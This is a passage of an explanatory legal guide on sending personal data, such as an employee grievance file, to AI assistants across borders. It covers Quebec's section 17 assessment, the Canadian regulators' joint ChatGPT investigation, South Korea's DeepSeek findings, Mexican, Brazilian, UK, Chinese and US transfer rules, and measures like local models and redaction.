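Before staff at a Quebec business send personal information to an AI tool outside the province, the business must decide whether the information will be safe there. Federal law instead lets a company send data to a provider abroad and holds the company responsible for what happens to it. Canada's four main private-sector privacy regulators have jointly investigated ChatGPT but did not rule on transfers.

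### What section 17 requires

The Quebec rule is section 17 of the province's private-sector privacy statute. The current version took effect in September 2023 as part of the Law 25 reform, according to a summary by the law firm Lavery. The section requires a privacy impact assessment that weighs at least the data's sensitivity, the purpose of its use, the protective measures and the law at the destination.

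The official text from Légis Québec ties the test of adequate protection to "generally recognized principles" of data protection but does not list them. *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), a five-year report on the province's privacy laws by Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, gives a likely list. It describes a set of principles, more than 50 years old, that have become a nearly universal standard. They include limits on collection and use, security, rights of access and correction, and recourse to an independent authority.

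In practice, a Quebec business has to study much the same things as a business doing an EU transfer impact assessment, although Quebec's "adequate" standard sounds less strict than the EU's "essentially equivalent".

The written agreement must reflect the assessment and any terms the parties agreed on to reduce the risks. The rule on service providers depends on where the provider is, so it would probably still cover a US company that ran its model on a server in Montreal.

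The location of the servers matters too. The Commission d'accès à l'information's *L'infonuagique (ou « Cloud Computing »)*, a 2015 fact sheet, treats using a cloud service as a communication of data. It warns that data may pass through several countries depending on how busy the provider's servers are, and tells businesses to check how information is protected even if it only passes through a place outside Quebec. One of its examples is an employer that doesn't know exactly where in the world the servers holding its staff files are. The fact sheet predates the current section 17 and the regulator has marked it as under revision, but its reasoning applies well to AI tools.

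Section 17 makes only one exception, for emergencies that threaten the life, health or safety of the person concerned. The Montreal office would therefore have to do the assessment even if everyone in the grievance file consented to the transfer.

### The Montreal grievances

Suppose the manager works in Montreal and her company is about to buy ChatGPT Enterprise. The time to do the assessment is before the purchase, because the night before she briefs the directors will be too late. Another section of the statute already requires a privacy impact assessment for any project to acquire an information system that will handle personal information. The company must consult its privacy officer from the start of the project.

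The statute does not specify whether one assessment can cover many prompts, but it calls for an effort proportionate to the sensitivity, purpose, quantity and distribution of the information, and to the medium that stores it. A company could reasonably write one assessment for the tool and list the kinds of information staff may enter. If the list covered only sales reports, the assessment would not justify sending a file of grievances.

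Some details in the file are exempt from section 17, which does not apply to information about how people perform their duties in a business, such as their names, job titles and work telephone numbers. This exemption probably does not cover accusations or interview notes, and it certainly does not cover a doctor's letter about sick leave.

Under the statute, information is sensitive if its nature or context gives people a high expectation of privacy. Medical information is a listed example, so the doctor's letter is sensitive. The accusations probably are too, since the accused colleagues have not yet had a chance to respond.

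The purpose is to give the directors a two-page summary, and they may not need to know anyone's diagnosis. If the manager leaves out the letter, there is less to justify in the assessment. Using the information for training would be a separate purpose. The statute lets a business share information with a service provider without consent, but only under a written contract that limits the provider to performing the service.

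The same contract must set out how the provider will keep the information confidential and bar the provider from retaining it after the contract ends. The provider must also report violations to the company's privacy officer without delay and let the officer check its compliance. A small business may struggle to get a large AI company to agree to such checks. The company should also review the settings described earlier, since OpenAI can store the file in Canada but does not commit to running the model there.

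Section 17 requires a company to consider the law in "the State in which the information would be communicated". If the company limits inference to the United States, it can study US law. If the provider may run the model anywhere in the world, the company would have to consider the law of every country where the prompt might go. Choosing Canadian storage does not by itself remove this requirement, because the server could be in Ontario, which is outside Quebec.

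A company that removed the doctor's letter, restricted processing to set locations, switched off training and web search, and signed a suitable contract could plausibly conclude that the protection was adequate. That conclusion would be much harder to defend if the company sent the whole file under worldwide routing. These are judgements, and the Quebec commission does not appear to have published a decision that applies section 17 to a cloud or AI service.

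The outcome is clearer if the manager uses a free personal account, because her employer has done no assessment for it and the consumer terms she accepted are not a written agreement between the employer and the provider.

A transfer made without the required assessment may also be a breach. Quebec's definition of a confidentiality incident includes any communication of personal information that the law does not authorise, and a business that skips the assessment has not met the conditions for communicating the information. If that reading is right, more transfers would count as breaches in Quebec than in the EU. The employer would have to record the incident in a register and, if it posed a risk of serious injury, promptly notify the Quebec commission and the people affected.

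The statute covers information that a business holds or communicates, and it is not expressly limited to people who live in Quebec. The Montreal office therefore probably has to assess the Madrid and Mexico City grievances too before it uploads them. If the three offices are separate companies, the Montreal office also needs an assessment before it emails its own grievances to Madrid.

### Notice and penalties

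When a business collects information from someone, it must tell them if the information could leave Quebec. It must also name the third parties, or categories of third parties, that need to receive the information. The duty to disclose transfers is less specific than the one the Irish High Court enforced against TikTok, because the business can write "outside Quebec" in its notice without listing countries.

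The duty to give notice applies only to information that a business collects from the person it concerns. In a grievance file, the information about an accused colleague comes from whoever complained, so the colleague may never receive the notice, despite having the most to lose from a leak.

The Quebec commission can impose administrative penalties on a business that fails to give this notice or communicates information unlawfully. The maximum is C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the previous year, whichever is greater. A business can avoid a penalty by giving the commission an undertaking to fix the problem and keeping to it.

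The commission can also prosecute unlawful communication as an offence. A court can fine a business between C$15,000 and C$25 million, or up to 4% of worldwide turnover if that is more, and double the fine for a repeat offence. A director or representative who ordered or authorised the offence is liable too. People who suffer harm can claim punitive damages of at least C$1,000 if the infringement was intentional or resulted from gross fault.

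These maximum fines are similar to those under the GDPR. But unlawful prompts are as hard to discover in Quebec as in the EU, so a high maximum does not mean that a fine is likely.

### Public bodies

A separate statute, *Accès aux documents des organismes publics* (Légis Québec), governs ministries and other public bodies, and its transfer rule closely matches section 17. According to guidance from the Gouvernement du Québec (2024), a public body must carry out a privacy impact assessment before it has personal information hosted outside the province, for example in another Canadian province. The body needs a written agreement with the host but does not have to send it to the Quebec commission, so the commission may not know that the information has left.

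Public bodies must also follow the Gouvernement du Québec's *Mesures applicables lors de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2025), a binding instruction on generative AI. Such restrictions can miss the riskiest uses. Quebec's Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, the ministry for cybersecurity and digital technology, once ordered public bodies to stop buying, testing and deploying AI assistants, for which they could have negotiated contracts. The order did not cover employees' occasional use of the free consumer versions of Copilot and ChatGPT, which requires no negotiated contract.

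### The joint investigation of ChatGPT

On 6 May 2026 the federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta regulators published the results of a three-year investigation of OpenAI, which began with one person's complaint that the company had used their personal information without consent. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) lists seven issues: appropriate purposes, consent, openness, accuracy, access and correction, retention, and accountability.

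The regulators accepted that OpenAI had legitimate reasons to develop ChatGPT. However, they found that, to train its models, it had collected far too much personal information from public websites and licensed sources, including information about health, political views and children. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators also found that it had not explained clearly enough what its training data contained and had not assessed how accurate ChatGPT was about people. All four found that OpenAI did too little to let people see, correct and delete their information.

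The regulators found that OpenAI used some ChatGPT conversations, which could include uploaded files, to improve its models. They considered this necessary and proportionate, partly because OpenAI separated the conversations from users' accounts and filtered out some identifying details. But the federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators decided that OpenAI needed users' express consent, because the filters could miss sensitive information and many users did not realise that human trainers might read what they had typed.

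The Quebec commission found that OpenAI had properly informed people who had an account or the mobile app, but not those who used the free website. It also found that OpenAI should have left training off by default in ChatGPT, because Quebec law requires privacy settings to start at the most protective level. OpenAI's published commitments do not include changing this default.

A user's express consent would not cover the complainants in a grievance file. The training findings also matter less for an approved business account. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not train on data from its business and education customers by default.

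The regulators found that OpenAI had released the models before it finished a formal policy on keeping and deleting personal information. It kept data from public websites for "as long as necessary to train successive iterations" of its models, which set no real limit. OpenAI has since adopted retention schedules.

The evidence is limited because OpenAI refused to let the investigators examine its systems, citing security and confidentiality. Much of what they know about how the company handles data comes from its own statements and interviews with its staff. The investigators also tested ChatGPT themselves between November 2023 and May 2024, but the chat window does not show users how long a provider keeps a file.

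### OpenAI's response and the four outcomes

OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but made changes. It had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and it told the regulators that it had built a new filter to mask names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data. It also promised that within three months it would warn people who use ChatGPT without an account, before their first prompt, that it may review their chats and train on them, and would advise them not to share sensitive information. It had six months to make exports of users' data clearer, and it must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met all its commitments.

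The regulators reached different conclusions because they apply different laws. "Well-founded" means a regulator found a violation, and "conditionally resolved" means it accepts the company's changes and promises as a solution if the company carries them out.

| Regulator | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Federal | Well-founded and conditionally resolved |
| Quebec | Purposes, access and correction, and accountability: well-founded and conditionally resolved. Consent and retention: well-founded and unresolved. No finding on openness or accuracy |
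| British Columbia and Alberta | OpenAI has no valid consent for the public web data behind its models and cannot obtain it. Its new measures do not cure this |

None of the four imposed a fine. The Quebec commission made further recommendations on consent and retention and may still investigate again or issue orders. British Columbia and Alberta consider OpenAI's promises insufficient but will monitor them.

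### What the investigation left open

The regulators examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although they said their findings might also apply to later models built in a similar way. They did not look at what business customers, developers or individual users do with the tool. None of the seven issues concerned whether personal information may leave a province or the country. The investigation therefore does not settle whether a Montreal employer may paste grievances into ChatGPT, or what the employer should conclude in its section 17 assessment.

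The movement of data across the border came up when OpenAI challenged the regulators' authority. OpenAI argued that it had no office or staff in Canada before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so Canadian law could not apply to its earlier work. The federal regulator's test is whether a company has a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. The regulators cited, among other things, OpenAI's Canadian users, its earlier collection of information about people in Canada, and its service's need to send personal information between Canada and the United States. They thus treated the transfer as a reason why Canadian law applied and did not consider whether it was lawful.

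OpenAI also argued that the privacy statutes do not cover answers that people generate for personal or domestic purposes. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and its partners replied that this exemption covers individuals, not companies running commercial services. As under the GDPR, a woman who asks about her sister's diagnosis may be exempt while the provider that receives the question is not.

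The ruling on jurisdiction could help a Quebec employer with its assessment. Recourse to an independent authority is one of the generally recognised principles, and the employer can now cite the Quebec commission's view that it can investigate OpenAI. However, the investigation ended after OpenAI had retired both models, which suggests that this recourse may be slow.

### The Quebec commission's proposed changes

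The Quebec commission's five-year report makes 74 recommendations. None of those on personal information deals specifically with transfers outside Quebec, but several would change the assessment that section 17 requires.

The commission wants the law to specify who is ultimately responsible for an assessment when several parties are involved, and suggests the organisation with legal custody of the information. For the grievance file, that would be the employer, even if the AI provider knows far more about where the data goes. The government would also be able to list situations that always require an assessment and others that never do. The list could spare businesses from assessing every low-risk tool, or make clear that AI assistants always need an assessment. Organisations would have to keep an internal register of their assessments, so an inspector could quickly check whether they had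 done one for ChatGPT.

Another proposal would make skipping a required assessment a specific violation. The regulator can arguably already penalise a business that transfers information without the required assessment, because that transfer is unlawful. The new violation would therefore matter more for systems that keep information inside Quebec.

The Commission d'accès à l'information also wants to limit administrative penalties to violations that it can establish objectively. It can usually establish whether a business did an assessment, but often not whether the business was right to call the protection adequate. The change could therefore make a missing assessment easier to penalise than a poor one, and an employer might be tempted to do only a superficial assessment. That would not be allowed in Ireland under the High Court's TikTok judgment.

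The regulator argues that procedural rules can burden harmless practices while letting risky ones continue as long as the organisation follows the procedure. It also says it lacks the money and staff for its work. Its budget for 2026–27 is C$12.2 million, with 92 full-time positions, up from C$8.3 million and 73 positions in 2021–22. A lack of resources may partly explain why it has not published a decision on section 17, though the rule is also only three years old.

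A committee of Quebec's legislature must now study the report and hear from interested people and organisations, according to a press release from the Commission d'accès à l'information (2026). Farmilo (2026) warns in *Quebec's access and privacy watchdog seeks a sweeping overhaul* that the report may not lead to changes soon.

### The federal accountability rule

Canada's federal private-sector law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), has no equivalent of section 17. Under its accountability principle, an organisation remains responsible for personal information that it transfers to another company for processing. The organisation must use a contract or other means to provide a comparable level of protection while the processor has the information. The same rule applies whether the processor is in Canada or abroad.

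The federal privacy commissioner's 2009 guidelines on cross-border processing treat a transfer of personal information to a foreign processor as a use of the information by the organisation that sends it. The organisation therefore doesn't need new consent if the processor uses the information only for the original purpose. It should tell people that their information may go abroad and that foreign authorities may be able to obtain it. In 2019 the commissioner considered requiring consent for these transfers but decided to keep the guidelines.

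A Toronto retailer that pastes a file of customer complaints into an approved US assistant needs a contract that protects the file, and it should have told its customers that their data might leave Canada. Unlike a Montreal retailer, it does not have to write an assessment of US law before the first prompt. The federal approach is cheaper and arguably more realistic for a small shop. But it doesn't require anyone to ask where the data is going until something goes wrong, and people using AI tools often don't notice when something has gone wrong.

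A Quebec business may have to follow both Quebec's privacy statute and the federal one, PIPEDA. The Government of Canada's *Organizations in the Province of Quebec Exemption Order* (2003) exempts businesses covered by the Quebec statute from PIPEDA, but only for information they handle within the province. According to an archived federal notice, *Quebec's An Act Respecting the Protection of Personal Information*, PIPEDA still applies when information crosses the province's borders. A Montreal retailer that uploads customer complaints to an AI assistant in the US should therefore meet Quebec's requirements and remain accountable under federal law.

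PIPEDA covers employee records like the grievance file only at federally regulated employers, such as banks, airlines and telecoms companies. Of the two laws, probably only Quebec's protects the complainants at a Montreal company that isn't federally regulated.

Federal enforcement is also weaker. When the ChatGPT report came out in May 2026, the federal commissioner could only make non-binding recommendations, whereas the three provincial regulators could issue orders. Bill C-27, an earlier attempt to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules, would have given the federal commissioner that power. It would still have allowed transfers to service providers without consent, as long as the organisation ensured equivalent protection by contract or other means. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

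## Mexico, South Korea and other countries

The Mexico City grievances come under Mexican law, which applies the same rules whether a company passes personal data to a recipient in Monterrey or in San Francisco. The result depends mostly on whether the recipient handles the data for the sender or for its own purposes.

### Mexico's 2025 law and its new enforcer

The Cámara de Diputados (2025), the lower house of Mexico's Congress, publishes the text of the country's current data protection law for private companies and individuals, the *Ley Federal de Protección de Datos Personales en Posesión de los Particulares*. The law took effect on 21 March 2025 and replaced a 2010 law of the same name. The same reform abolished INAI, the independent institute that had enforced the old law, and transferred its oversight of private companies to the Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Government.

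Legal60's *Disappearance Of The National Institute For Transparency, Access To Information* points out that the ministry has neither INAI's constitutional autonomy nor its panel of commissioners. The regulator is now part of the executive, although companies can challenge its decisions in court.

On 12 July 2026 the ministry fined the Mexican Football Federation 42,849,095 pesos over photographs collected for FAN ID, a system that registers football fans. According to Chambers' *SABG's approach to data privacy enforcement following the FAN ID decision*, the ministry found that the privacy notice did not identify the photographs as sensitive data, and objected to the federation's use of a website checkbox to obtain consent. The federation could still challenge the decision when Baker McKenzie published *Mexico record USD 2.14 million fine for biometric data processing* (2026).

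### Transfers and remissions

Mexican law defines a transfer as any communication of personal data, inside or outside the country, to someone other than the person concerned, the controller or the processor. Sending data to a processor is therefore not a transfer. The 2011 Regulation under the old law calls it a "remission" and does not require the sender to notify the people concerned or get their consent.

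The executive had 90 days under the 2025 reform to update the regulations, but it does not appear to have replaced the 2011 Regulation. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide by the Mexican law firm Nader Hayaux & Goebel, still treats the Regulation as a supplement to the statute.

Suppose the Mexico City office has a business account with a US provider that uses prompts only to produce answers. The provider is a processor, so pasting in the grievance file is a remission, even if the model runs in another country. The Mexico City office mainly needs a suitable contract, whereas the Madrid office would need a legal ground for the same prompt and the Montreal office would need a written assessment. The Regulation also sets conditions for cloud services sold on standard terms, such as requiring the provider to disclose its subcontractors and delete the data when the service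 ends.

A prompt entered through a free account, however, is a transfer if the provider trains its own models on what users type, because the provider is then using the data for its own purposes. Under the Chamber of Deputies' *Federal Law on the Protection of Personal Data Held by Private Individuals* (2025, English translation), the sender must give the recipient its privacy notice and the purposes to which the people concerned agreed, and the recipient takes on the same obligations as the sender. An employee who clicks through a chatbot's consumer terms does not give the provider the notice or those purposes.

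The office would also need consent unless an exemption applied. For most data, people are treated as consenting if they have received the notice and not objected. Health data requires express written consent, with a signature or another way of authenticating the person, so a ticked box alone would not be enough for the doctor's letter.

One exemption covers transfers between companies in the same group that follow the same internal processes and policies, so the office can probably email grievance files to Montreal without consent. Another covers transfers necessary to maintain the legal relationship with the person concerned. An employer could argue that this includes transfers needed to investigate a grievance, but an investigation does not require sending the file to a free chatbot.

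Law firms disagree about whether a privacy notice must still mention transfers. The 2010 law listed them among the notice's required contents, but Article 15 of the new law does not. Article 35, however, requires the notice to contain a clause showing whether the person accepts the transfer. Nobody can sensibly accept or refuse a transfer that the notice leaves out, so a company planning one should describe it. Neither article requires the company to name the destination country.

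In Mexico, the maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is 320,000 times an official unit of account, or about 36 million pesos at the unit's 2025 value. The maximum doubles for sensitive data.

No published decision by the ministry or INAI appears to address prompts sent abroad. MVS's *Advierte Anticorrupción por riesgo en el uso de datos personales* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 the ministry warned against handling sensitive information with "cheap" or generic software. A headline of the same date in IT Masters Mag's *Noticias sobre Gobierno* describes a ministry alert about free-licence content management systems (software for running websites) in government. The two reports probably concern the same warning, so the warning is poor evidence of the ministry's view of AI tools.

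### South Korea's findings on DeepSeek

South Korea's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), has ruled more directly on prompts. DeepSeek launched its chatbot there in January 2025, and within weeks the PIPC began asking how the company handled data. In mid-February DeepSeek suspended new downloads on the PIPC's recommendation, but existing users could keep using the app.

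The PIPC published its findings on 24 April 2025. At launch, DeepSeek had sent users' personal data to three companies in China and one in the United States without obtaining consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, had received the text of users' prompts and information about their devices, networks and apps. Volcano is an affiliate of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

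DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud services to improve security and the user interface. The PIPC considered it unnecessary to send prompts for this purpose, and DeepSeek stopped doing so on 10 April. The PIPC also found that DeepSeek had trained on prompts without letting users opt out, and had no age check even though it said it did not accept children under 14. DeepSeek corrected both problems during the inspection.

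The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek immediately destroy the prompts it had sent to Volcano, establish a lawful basis for its transfers and publish its privacy policy in Korean. It also recommended that the company improve its security and appoint a representative in South Korea. If DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would have the force of an order, and the company would have 60 days to report what it had done. The PIPC did not fine DeepSeek. The company returned to South Korean app stores on 28 April with a revised privacy policy.

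This outcome was much milder than Italy's ban because the regulators objected to different things. The PIPC found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to another company without telling users or asking their permission, not that China was too unsafe a destination. DeepSeek could correct this by stopping the transfers and rewriting its policy. Berlin's objection, that Chinese authorities can access the data, is much harder for a Chinese company to address.

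DeepSeek's users could not tell from the provider's country who else would receive their prompts, and neither could people who chose Mistral because it was French. The case also shows the limits of a deletion order, since a regulator in Seoul cannot easily check whether a cloud company in Beijing has destroyed every copy.

### What a Korean employer would need

The DeepSeek findings concern a provider's treatment of its users, but South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act also covers employers. Its rule on overseas transfers covers giving data to another organisation abroad, letting one view it, hiring a processor abroad and storing data abroad. Sending a prompt to a foreign processor is therefore an overseas transfer, so the distinction between processors and other recipients matters less in South Korea than in Mexico, where it decides most cases.

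An organisation can transfer personal data abroad with the person's separate consent. It can also transfer data without that consent if it needs to outsource processing or storage to perform a contract with the person, and if it discloses details including the data, destination country, recipient and purpose in its privacy policy or directly to the person. Other grounds cover transfers to recipients with a certification that the PIPC recognises and to countries that the PIPC considers to offer equivalent protection.

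A Seoul office that wanted to paste grievances into a US assistant could not safely assume that the outsourcing ground applied, because the company can perform its employment contracts with the complainants without an AI summary for its directors. The argument for relying on that ground is stronger for a payroll tool, for example. Without another ground, the office would need separate consent from everyone in the file, including the people accused.

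In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, fined the payment company Kakao Pay about 6 billion won for sending data on roughly 40 million users to Alipay in Singapore without their consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored customers, and the PIPC ordered Alipay to destroy it. Kakao Pay's transfers were systematic and far larger than a file pasted into an AI tool, but the order matters for tools that train on prompts. If a provider trains a model on unlawfully transferred data, deleting the original file may not satisfy the regulator.

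The PIPC also fined OpenAI in 2023 for being late to report a leak that affected 687 ChatGPT users in South Korea. The fine was small, at 3.6 million won, and did not concern transfers.

### Brazil's fixed clauses

Like the GDPR, Brazil's general data protection law requires an exporter of personal data to have an adequacy decision, contractual safeguards or another listed ground. Resolution 19, a 2024 regulation from Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD), contains the details relevant to AI prompts.

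Brazil's regulation distinguishes a transfer, in which an exporter sends data to an importer, from "international collection", in which a company abroad collects data directly from the person it describes. A woman in São Paulo who types her symptoms into a US chatbot gives her data directly to the provider, so that step is not a transfer, though the provider may still have to comply with the rest of Brazilian law. If her employer pastes her medical letter into the chatbot, the employer is an exporter.

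An employer using a US provider would usually rely on the standard clauses issued by Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD. The parties must use the ANPD's text in full and unchanged, and they had until August 2025 to add it to existing contracts. EU clauses do not automatically suffice, so a company that has signed a provider's European data terms should check whether the provider also offers Brazilian ones.

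The controller must also publish information in Portuguese about its transfers, including their purpose and the destination country. Worldwide routing makes it difficult to name the country, as it does under the similar duty that the Irish court enforced against TikTok.

The choice of provider can remove the need for contractual clauses. Brazil and the EU recognised each other's data protection as adequate in early 2026, so the São Paulo office could send a prompt to a French company without such clauses. It would still need to know whether the French company passed the prompt to anyone in the United States.

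Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) has acted against an AI developer over model training rather than cross-border transfers. In July 2024 it stopped Meta from training its models on Brazilians' posts, and it lifted the ban the following month after Meta agreed to changes.

### The UK's lower bar for destinations

The UK kept the GDPR's transfer rules after it left the EU but has since changed the standard that a destination must meet. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has required protection there to be "not materially lower" than in the UK, whereas the EU requires protection "essentially equivalent" to its own.

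The government applies the test when it approves a country. An exporter that relies on contractual clauses must apply it too, but only has to reach its conclusion "reasonably and proportionately", considering circumstances that include the nature and volume of the data. A London office could therefore justify a short assessment for a list of job titles but would need a more careful one for medical letters. The Irish High Court's demand for an adequate assessment does not bind the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Even under the gentler UK wording, a British employer would be unwise to copy its assessment from a provider's web page.

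For many prompts, the change makes no practical difference, because the UK already allows transfers to US companies that have joined the UK extension to the Data Privacy Framework. The London office should check for that extension, since a provider can be certified for EU data without joining it. If the provider has joined, the office doesn't need contractual clauses or its own assessment of US law.

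The new test will be more useful for providers outside the extension and for sub-processors in countries that the UK has not approved. When Microsoft turns Claude on by default in Copilot, the test may also help UK customers who notice the change to justify the processing abroad.

The ICO's best-known chatbot case, which it closed in 2024, was about whether Snap had properly assessed the risks of its My AI assistant, not about where users' messages went.

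### China's thresholds and the doctor's letter

China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires an exporter to use one of three procedures: a government security assessment, an official standard contract filed with the authorities, or certification. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the system. Letting an organisation abroad view data that stays on a Chinese server also counts as an export.

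In March 2024 the CAC exempted many smaller exports. The result depends on how many people's data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the same year. For companies that do not run critical infrastructure, the main thresholds are:

| Exported since 1 January | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Data on fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | None |
| Non-sensitive data on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
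| Non-sensitive data on more than 1 million people, or sensitive data on at least 10,000 | Security assessment |

A Shanghai office could send a US AI assistant a file of ordinary customer complaints without any of these procedures. If the file contained one doctor's letter, it would include sensitive data and the exemption would no longer apply, so removing the letter could change the company's legal position as well as the privacy risk. Separately, transfers of "important data", a category that concerns national security and the public interest, require a security assessment regardless of how many people the data covers.

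Another exemption covers employee data that a company needs to send abroad to manage staff across borders, if it does so under lawful workplace rules or a collective contract. This could plausibly cover sending a grievance to the group's human resources department in Montreal. It is harder to apply to an AI provider, since the company would have to show that it needed to send the file to the provider to manage staff.

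An exempt exporter must still tell people about the export, carry out an impact assessment and, where it relies on consent, obtain separate consent for sending the data abroad.

Chinese authorities enforce these rules against ordinary businesses. In September 2025 they announced a penalty against Dior's Shanghai company, which had sent customers' data to its headquarters in France without using any of the three procedures. The case did not involve AI, but an in-house chatbot that a French parent company runs for its Chinese staff would raise the same problem.

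### US limits on data going to countries of concern

The United States has no general federal law restricting transfers of personal data, so a Chicago office usually doesn't need a transfer ground to send a prompt to a provider in Canada or France. However, a Justice Department national security rule, in force since April 2025, restricts deals that would give certain countries or people access to large amounts of sensitive data on Americans. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also covers companies based in them and many of the companies they own.

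The threshold for "bulk" data is 10,000 people for health or financial data, 1,000 for biometric identifiers and 100 for human genomes. The rule combines transactions over 12 months, so an employer could not avoid it by splitting a database into many small uploads. Pseudonymised and encrypted data also count. The grievance file would fall far below the health threshold, but a hospital's patient list could exceed it.

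Selling or licensing such data to a Chinese company is prohibited. A company may hire a Chinese vendor only if it follows security measures set by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. These must prevent the vendor from seeing data that it can read and link to people. A chatbot needs readable text to produce a summary, so a company could hardly meet this condition while using a Chinese provider's hosted assistant for bulk health records. Patients' consent would not help, because the rule protects national security.

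An employer's lack of knowledge matters more here than under the privacy laws, because the restrictions generally apply to Americans who act "knowingly", which includes those who reasonably should have known. An employer may not meet that standard if one employee uploads data secretly, but it would have a weaker defence if it had ignored months of network logs of staff using DeepSeek.

The rule also covers data that comes out of a model. In one of the Justice Department's examples, the US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' bulk health data, and the chatbot can reproduce some of it. The subsidiary may not license the chatbot to its parent company, even though revealing the data is not the chatbot's main purpose. Keeping the original records on American servers would therefore not be enough to comply.

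### How the rules compare

The table describes what an employer would need to send a prompt about other people. "None known" means no published decision appears to address the transfer of prompts under that law.

| Law | What triggers the rule | What the sender needs first | Who enforces it | AI case on transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A separate organisation outside the EEA receives the data or can see it | An adequacy decision, safeguards such as standard clauses with an assessment, or a narrow exception | National data protection authorities | Berlin's finding against DeepSeek; none known on employees' prompts |
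| Quebec | The data leaves the province | A written assessment that finds adequate protection, and a written agreement | Commission d'accès à l'information | None known; the ChatGPT investigation did not cover transfers |
| Mexico | Anyone other than a processor receives the data, in Mexico or abroad | Notice and consent, unless an exemption applies; for a processor, a contract | Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Government | None known |
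| South Korea | An organisation abroad receives, views, processes or stores the data | Separate consent or another listed ground, such as necessary outsourcing with disclosure | PIPC | DeepSeek, 2025: prompts sent to Volcano without consent |
| Brazil | An exporter sends the data to an importer abroad | An adequacy decision, the ANPD's unaltered clauses or another listed ground | ANPD | None known; the Meta case concerned training |
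| UK | A separate organisation outside the UK receives the data or can see it | An approved destination, safeguards that meet the "not materially lower" test, or a narrow exception | ICO | None known; the Snap case concerned risk assessment |
| China | An organisation abroad receives the data or can see it | A security assessment, standard contract or certification, unless exempt; an impact assessment in any case | CAC, with the police in some cases | None known |
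| US Justice Department rule | A country of concern, or a person or company linked to one, gets access to bulk sensitive data | CISA's security measures for vendors; sales and licences are prohibited | Justice Department | None known; the rule includes a chatbot example |

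## Measures that keep personal data from leaving

An employer that cannot meet these conditions, or would rather not, can try to stop personal data from crossing the border. It can run the model itself, pay for processing in a fixed region, block AI tools on staff devices, or remove names and other identifiers from prompts before sending them.

### A model on the organisation's own machines

Some AI companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. If the Madrid office runs one of these open-weight models on its own server in the building, the grievance file moves only between the manager's laptop and that server. No AI provider receives the file, so no provider can keep a copy or train on it, and there is no transfer under the EU test.

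A model's country of origin doesn't determine whether using it transfers personal data abroad. Regulators objected to DeepSeek's app, which sends prompts to China, but a company that downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it in Madrid sends nothing to DeepSeek.

Data can still leave in other ways. If the model can search the web, its queries go to a search company. A maintenance firm abroad may log in to the server, or colleagues at the separate Mexican company may have access to stored chats. Either would count as making data available outside the EEA.

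The employer has to pay for the hardware and for people to maintain and secure it. The model may also be weaker than the best commercial ones, though perhaps not by much. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested how well 15 model configurations could identify people from interviews, and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five most accurate. That is a narrow task, and the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than an office PC has. A smaller model may be good enough for a two-page summary, but if it isn't, staff may go back to ChatGPT.

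### A business account fixed to a region

Fixing inference to a region changes little besides where the model runs. The Madrid office would benefit most from it by contracting with the provider's Irish company, choosing Europe for both storage and inference, and turning off web search. The gaps described earlier, such as text extraction and support staff abroad, would remain.

The Montreal office gains less, because it would still need a section 17 assessment, though one that covers fewer countries.

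Staff have to change little under this measure because they can keep using a familiar assistant. The employer may pay more and have to wait for some models and features. It also has to get staff to use the business account instead of their personal accounts.

### Blocking and warning software

The simplest software blocks connections to a list of AI websites. More elaborate products inspect what someone pastes or uploads, and stop it or show a warning if they find something like a patient number. With a warning, unlike the other measures, users learn that they are about to send data to another company, which they may not have realised, but they can still click past it.

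Lists of websites go out of date, and they may miss an AI feature inside software that the employer has approved. They also don't cover a personal phone, or an outsider's notetaker like the one that joined the Ontario hospital's meeting. Software that inspects text makes the same kinds of mistakes as redaction software, and if it warns about every email signature, people will probably stop reading the warnings.

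Inspecting prompts also means monitoring staff. The employer then has to justify and protect a new collection of personal data, which may include grievances contained in the prompts.

### Removing names before the prompt is sent

Redaction software works between the chat window and the provider. It looks for identifiers, replaces each with a placeholder and sends on the rest.

Detectors use three main methods, often in combination. Fixed patterns find data with a regular format, such as phone numbers and bank accounts. Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to label words as names of people, places or organisations, partly from the words around them. The third method is to tell a large language model to list every identifier in the text. Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, combines fixed patterns with named-entity recognition.

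Suppose the file contains the sentence "María López accused Javier Ruiz on 3 May". The provider receives "PERSON_1 accused PERSON_2 on DATE_1", while a table on the employer's machine records what each placeholder stands for. When the answer comes back, the software uses the table to replace the placeholders with the original names and date.

This works only if each person has the same placeholder throughout. The software has to recognise that "María", "Ms López" and "M.L." are one person, or the summary may confuse the accuser with the accused. The model may also drop or alter a placeholder, so someone should check the restored answer before it goes to the directors. Some sensitive facts have to stay in, because a summary of a dispute about sick leave is not much use without any mention of illness.

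The detector must itself run locally. If the employer asks a US provider's model to find the names, it has already sent them abroad.

### How much the detectors miss

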